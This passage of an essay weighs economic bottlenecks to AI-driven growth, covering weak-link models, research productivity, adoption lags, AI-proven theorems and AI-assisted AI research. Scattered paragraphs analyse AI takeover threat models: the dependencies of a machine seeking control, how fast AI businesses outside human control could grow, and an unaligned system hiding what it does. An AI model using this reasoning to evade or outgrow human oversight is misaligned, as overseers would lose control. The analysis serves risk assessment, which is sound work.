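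Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the idea to the American economy. They treat production as a chain of tasks that all have to be done, so that the weakest links hold back the rest. How badly they do so depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share c of all costs, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

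(1 / (1 − c))^(σ / (1 − σ))

When σ is ½, the exponent is 1 and the formula gives the same limit as Amdahl's law. Jones and Tonetti mostly use 0.3, which makes tasks harder to substitute for one another. The table applies their formula to three cases.

| Tasks done with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
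| Half of all paid labour (a third of the economy) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of everything | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Perfect, unlimited software would make the country at most about 2% richer, unless σ is well above ½. As the bottom row shows, the result depends heavily on σ, and at σ = 1 the gain would be infinite. Jones and Tonetti mention an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour, which supports a value below 1, but nobody has measured it for an economy in which machines do nearly all the work.

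### From weak links to growth

Jones and Tonetti also estimated what would have happened if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks. The private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth. Improving machines at tasks they already do soon stops helping, and most growth comes from giving machines more tasks.

To measure how much work machines had taken over, they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when each one was automated. They call this measurement "heroic". For private business, they find that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at their tasks, but that minimum falls to 0.1 points if the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported.

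They forecast that if machines keep improving as they have in business generally, income per person in 2060 will be only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income only means that the equations no longer describe a real economy. Even in this faster scenario, growth explodes only after machines have taken over the last weak links.

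The long-run forecast is extremely sensitive. When the share of work done by people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, the model's growth rate settles at

Φn / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, set at 1% a year, and Φ measures how strongly extra income feeds back into new ideas and more automation. Jones and Tonetti get a Φ of 0.95 for the slow version, which implies growth of 19% a year in the very distant future. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9%, and anything above 1 gives an explosion. The fast version has a Φ of about 2.

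In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to these weak links. On the optimists' side, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of 30% or more by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario that Jones was presenting in July 2026. Bayesian Investor expects automation to arrive earlier than Jones allows. Both sides can accept the arithmetic of weak links. They disagree about how soon machines will be able to do the jobs that now look hardest to automate, and records of past automation are poor evidence about that if the new machines can learn most jobs.

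Jones and Tonetti list comforting a patient with dementia, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten among the jobs that may need people for decades. These jobs matter for national income, which counts what people are willing to pay for. A machine trying to gain control would not need kindergartens, but it would depend on other weak links, such as chip factories, power stations and the people who maintain them.

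### Ideas that get harder to find

The model's link from research to progress comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They divided the rate of progress in several fields by the number of researchers, and found that this ratio had fallen almost everywhere they looked. Keeping up the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, they estimated that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

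In Jones and Tonetti's version, the growth rate of the stock of ideas Q is proportional to

research effort / Q³

so when the stock doubles, keeping up the same percentage growth takes eight times as much research. A permanent thousandfold increase in research effort would eventually leave the stock of ideas only ten times as large as it would otherwise have been.

This is better evidence for the sceptics than the IQ of Nobel laureates, because it covers whole fields over decades. But Bloom and his co-authors counted researchers by dividing spending on research by the wages of skilled workers, so their figures measure what happens when a field adds more people of roughly human ability. They don't show whether a problem that takes 18 times as many people would take a better mind much less extra time, or would need 18 times as many experiments whoever ran them.

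### Slow adoption and other people

Narayanan and Kapoor rest much of their case in *AI as Normal Technology* on how slowly people adopt new technology. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slow process in which people and organisations change how they work. Factories could buy electric motors decades before electricity made them much more productive. Owners first had to rebuild their factories around many small motors instead of one big steam engine, and to retrain and reorganise their staff. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, though it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because users have good reason to wait for evidence.

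However, such delays are a choice, and firms that move faster can overtake those that wait. This competitive pressure is stronger between armies or rival states than between hospitals.

In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus describes an obstacle beyond adoption, which he calls "friction". The term comes from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz and covers everything that goes wrong when a plan is carried out. Elkus argues that the main source of friction is other people. For example, Vladimir Putin planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine with a small circle, and informants, spies and officials told him what he wanted to hear. When ride-hailing companies managed their drivers by algorithm, drivers banded together to trigger higher fares. Elkus complains that in stories about an AI takeover, only the humans suffer from friction, although the AI depends on people for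 everything it does in the physical world.

He doesn't think this decisively refutes such stories. One of his examples is that health authorities failed to get Americans to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic, but if people are that hard to organise, they would also be hard to organise against an AI. Friction would slow the defenders as well as the attacker, and it would help whichever side needed less cooperation.

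### Ways round a bottleneck

Amodei treats most of the limits he lists as temporary, except for the laws of physics. He thinks the others hold intelligence back severely at first, but that it "increasingly routes around" them, for example through new laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals.

The Covid-19 vaccines show how much a bottleneck can slow progress and how much people can loosen it. In January 2020, scientists at Moderna and the US government settled on a vaccine design within days of seeing the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, so a perfect designer would have saved only a few days out of eleven months. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, had taken about four years. Governments cut the time by paying for factories before the trial results came in and letting stages overlap, though the volunteers' immune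 systems still took as long as usual to respond.

Better judgement can also reduce the number of slow steps. If nine out of ten drugs fail in human trials, developers need ten trials on average for each success. If better selection of candidates raised the success rate to half, they would need only two, even if each trial took just as long. The weak-link formula leaves out this effect because the amount of slow work is fixed in it.

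In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader doubted that anybody could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. That is a fair reason for uncertainty, but it isn't evidence that any particular bottleneck can be sped up or avoided. A comment there suggested that human-like robots could run real-world experiments at least ten times as fast as people do. That may be true of pipetting and building apparatus, but robots wouldn't shorten an experiment that has to wait for a mouse to age.

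Jerry Kaplan argues in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, 2026) that self-improvement can't run away, because nearly every process reaches a point where no further improvement is possible. His example is a web browser that takes ten seconds to fetch a page, then one, then a tenth. No programmer can make it deliver the page before the user asks for it. That limit is real, but the browser becomes a hundred times as fast on the way to it, and his argument doesn't establish how far above human performance the limit for AI is.

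### Bottlenecks in a contest for power

All these limits apply to total output, but the outcome of a contest depends on relative advantage. Slow experiments and chaos hold back both sides, so a modest lead could still be decisive. Suppose each side in a conflict needs one day to plan and nine days to move its forces. A machine that plans instantly cuts the total time by only 10%, but its forces always arrive a day before the other side's.

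This reply works less well for a machine that has to grow before it can win. Suppose AI-run businesses outside human control begin with 1% of the world economy, and the rest grows at 2% a year. If bottlenecks hold the AI businesses to 10% growth a year, they need 61 years to match the rest of the economy in size, compared with 19 years at 30% growth. Bottlenecks therefore greatly affect how long people have to notice and respond.

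AI could do serious damage without raising economic growth. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damaging a single link can do great harm. For example, someone could use an AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Under the formula, if a task takes up 2% of the work, doing it infinitely fast raises output by only 2%, while making it a hundred times slower cuts output by two-thirds, at least until people find a substitute.

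Kaplan suggests that the defence against harmful AI is beneficial AI, since a system that can find thousands of software flaws can probably help fix them too. That is a good reason to doubt that one AI would be unopposed. But this defence depends on defenders having systems about as good as the attacker's and installing the fixes in time, so slow adoption is a problem here too.

The human constraints Amodei describes also apply unevenly. He notes that a system with the right goals would not want to break laws or harm people to get things done faster. A system without those goals could skip ethics review, but it would have to hide what it was doing, which would also slow it down.

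### Mathematics, where little has to wait

If the outside world limits what intelligence can achieve, AI should advance fastest in the fields that depend least on the outside world. Mathematics is the clearest case. It needs no laboratory, and a program called Lean can check each step of a proof written in its formal language.

In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. This was the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved; the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each. Less than a month later, OpenAI released hundreds of solutions to other open problems, according to De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

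A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November, by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the number of primes below any given number stays very close to a known smooth formula. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the 17-million-line proof, which dozens of people had compiled and several independently written programs had checked. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors and confirmed that the proof also covers a wider family of functions.

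Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The problem is an algebraic relative of P versus NP and had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two ways to combine the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly. The new proofs show that no formula-like procedure can do the same for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. In *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it the year's most important result in the field, "for now".

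These results go against the idea that the best human mathematicians were close to the limit of what a mind can prove. Neuroskeptic (2026) recalls in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* that only weeks earlier, experts had talked of AI proving the hypothesis by perhaps 2050. It is unclear how much of the credit belongs to Alpöge. Neuroskeptic has seen nobody suggest that Alpöge would have proved the hypothesis without Claude, and adds that AI agents have since proved serious theorems with no human input.

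In the same post, Neuroskeptic explains why so little of this carries over to biology. Lean rejects every false proof, so an AI can try a vast number of approaches and build on each proved step with complete confidence. Experimental data never give that confidence, and a missing proof almost never holds up progress in biology or the social sciences. Neuroskeptic expects physics to benefit sooner, since so much of physics is getting the mathematics right.

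Even in mathematics, the bottleneck has moved, from proving theorems to understanding the proofs. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said of the Riemann proof, "We don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). Terence Tao, also quoted there, wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining and simplifying proofs. Rubinstein has begun a guide for human readers, but at 265 pages it still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove, and for those readers have to trust the Lean version. De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that a proof should give people insight, which this one so far doesn't. The lack of insight is a serious loss for mathematicians, but it limits a machine less, because a machine could use a result that no person understands.

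### Paid work

Most paid work needs judgement about what a client wants, and no program can check the result as Lean checks a proof. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

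The clients, the projects and the rest of the world had not changed in those thirteen months, so most of what held the earlier agents back was their own lack of ability, which better models could fix.

A success rate of 41% is still hard to build a business on. If a job requires five such projects to succeed, and their outcomes are independent, the whole job succeeds about 1% of the time. At 90% per project, it would succeed 59% of the time. An employer also has to check every result, because failures aren't obvious. An agent's economic value may therefore stay low while its success rate climbs, and then rise quickly.

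*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reports tests of six recent models on tasks from the work of Epoch's own staff. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. When graded by hand against that standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

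Fable 5.2 had zero passes but averaged 82%. A reader who saw only the passes would think the models useless for this work, while one who saw only the average might expect them to replace the staff. The faults Epoch lists are mental ones, so they are evidence that the best public models lack some of the abilities a superintelligence would have by definition. We can learn little from them about how the world would limit a system that had those abilities.

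### AI that helps to build AI

AI research is the bottleneck that matters most for the intelligence explosion, the idea Chollet originally argued against. Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of whether AI is speeding up the lab's research. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the lab's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. The lab attributed one new model's unusually good score to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief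 credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

The lab released several models between the two statements, so the facts may have changed. Both statements could also be true at once. If ideas in AI are getting harder to find, as Bloom and his co-authors found in other fields, then even a steady rate of progress takes more research every year, and AI may be doing some of the extra work. More computing power could also keep progress steady, and neither statement gives enough detail to distinguish the two explanations.

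A change that needs one comment from an engineer counts towards the 88%, even if AI did nearly everything else. The figure therefore isn't the share of the work that people do. If it were, the formula would cap the speed-up at 1.14.

In AI research, experiments are often the slow and expensive step, and one can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models choose experiments. On eight open-ended research tasks, each model designed experiments and drew conclusions while a fixed coding agent ran them, so programming skill could not determine the results. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

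This is direct evidence that judgement can reduce a physical bottleneck. Suppose experiments take 60% of a project's time and everything else takes 40%. Doing everything else instantly would make the project 1.7 times as fast. If the project also needed 2.3 times fewer experiments, it would be 3.8 times as fast. But eight tasks are a small sample, and their results could be scored. Epoch's complaint that models settle for first attempts and familiar ideas suggests that they do worse when the job includes deciding which question to ask.

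### Why national productivity has hardly moved

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026). That is near the average since the Second World War and at the low end of the range for the past two years.

The weak-link formula predicts a small figure like this one even if AI is very useful to those who use it, so the contrast with the Riemann hypothesis does not show that intelligence counts for little. If AI doubled the speed of 5% of all work, total productivity would rise by 2.6%. Spread over four years, that would add about 0.6 percentage points a year, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary swings. Firms that adopt a new technology also spend heavily at first on training and reorganisation. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock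 and Chad Syverson have argued that official statistics count this spending but miss much of the lasting value it creates, so measured productivity can look poor just as the technology is coming into wide use.

The figure does show that anyone who expected models like those of 2026 to transform the whole economy within a year or two of release was wrong, and that Narayanan and Kapoor have been right about the pace so far.

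### What a lag can reveal about far abler systems

A gap between what AI can do and what it changes may arise because the systems lack some ability the job needs, or because the world is slow to respond to abilities they already have. Better models remove the first cause, as they did for much of the Remote Labor Index. The second would also delay a superintelligence, at least at first, because trials, building work and replacing old machinery take time.

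The productivity record mixes the two, so it can't be extrapolated to systems far beyond today's. Weak links also make it hard to tell early on which path growth will take. In one possible future in the slower version of Jones and Tonetti's model, machines take over every task and growth eventually explodes. In another, 3% of tasks always need people and growth eventually falls back to a low rate. The two paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years, so decades of modest growth would fit either.

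The tasks that still need people are more informative than growth figures. If AI did 99% of the work of running a chip factory but the last 1% needed a technician's hands, the technicians could still stop production. How long a superintelligence would need people therefore depends on what has been built before it arrives. Few robots could do that last 1% if it arrived in 2026. The delay would be much shorter if companies had already automated their factories, warehouses and power stations for ordinary commercial reasons.
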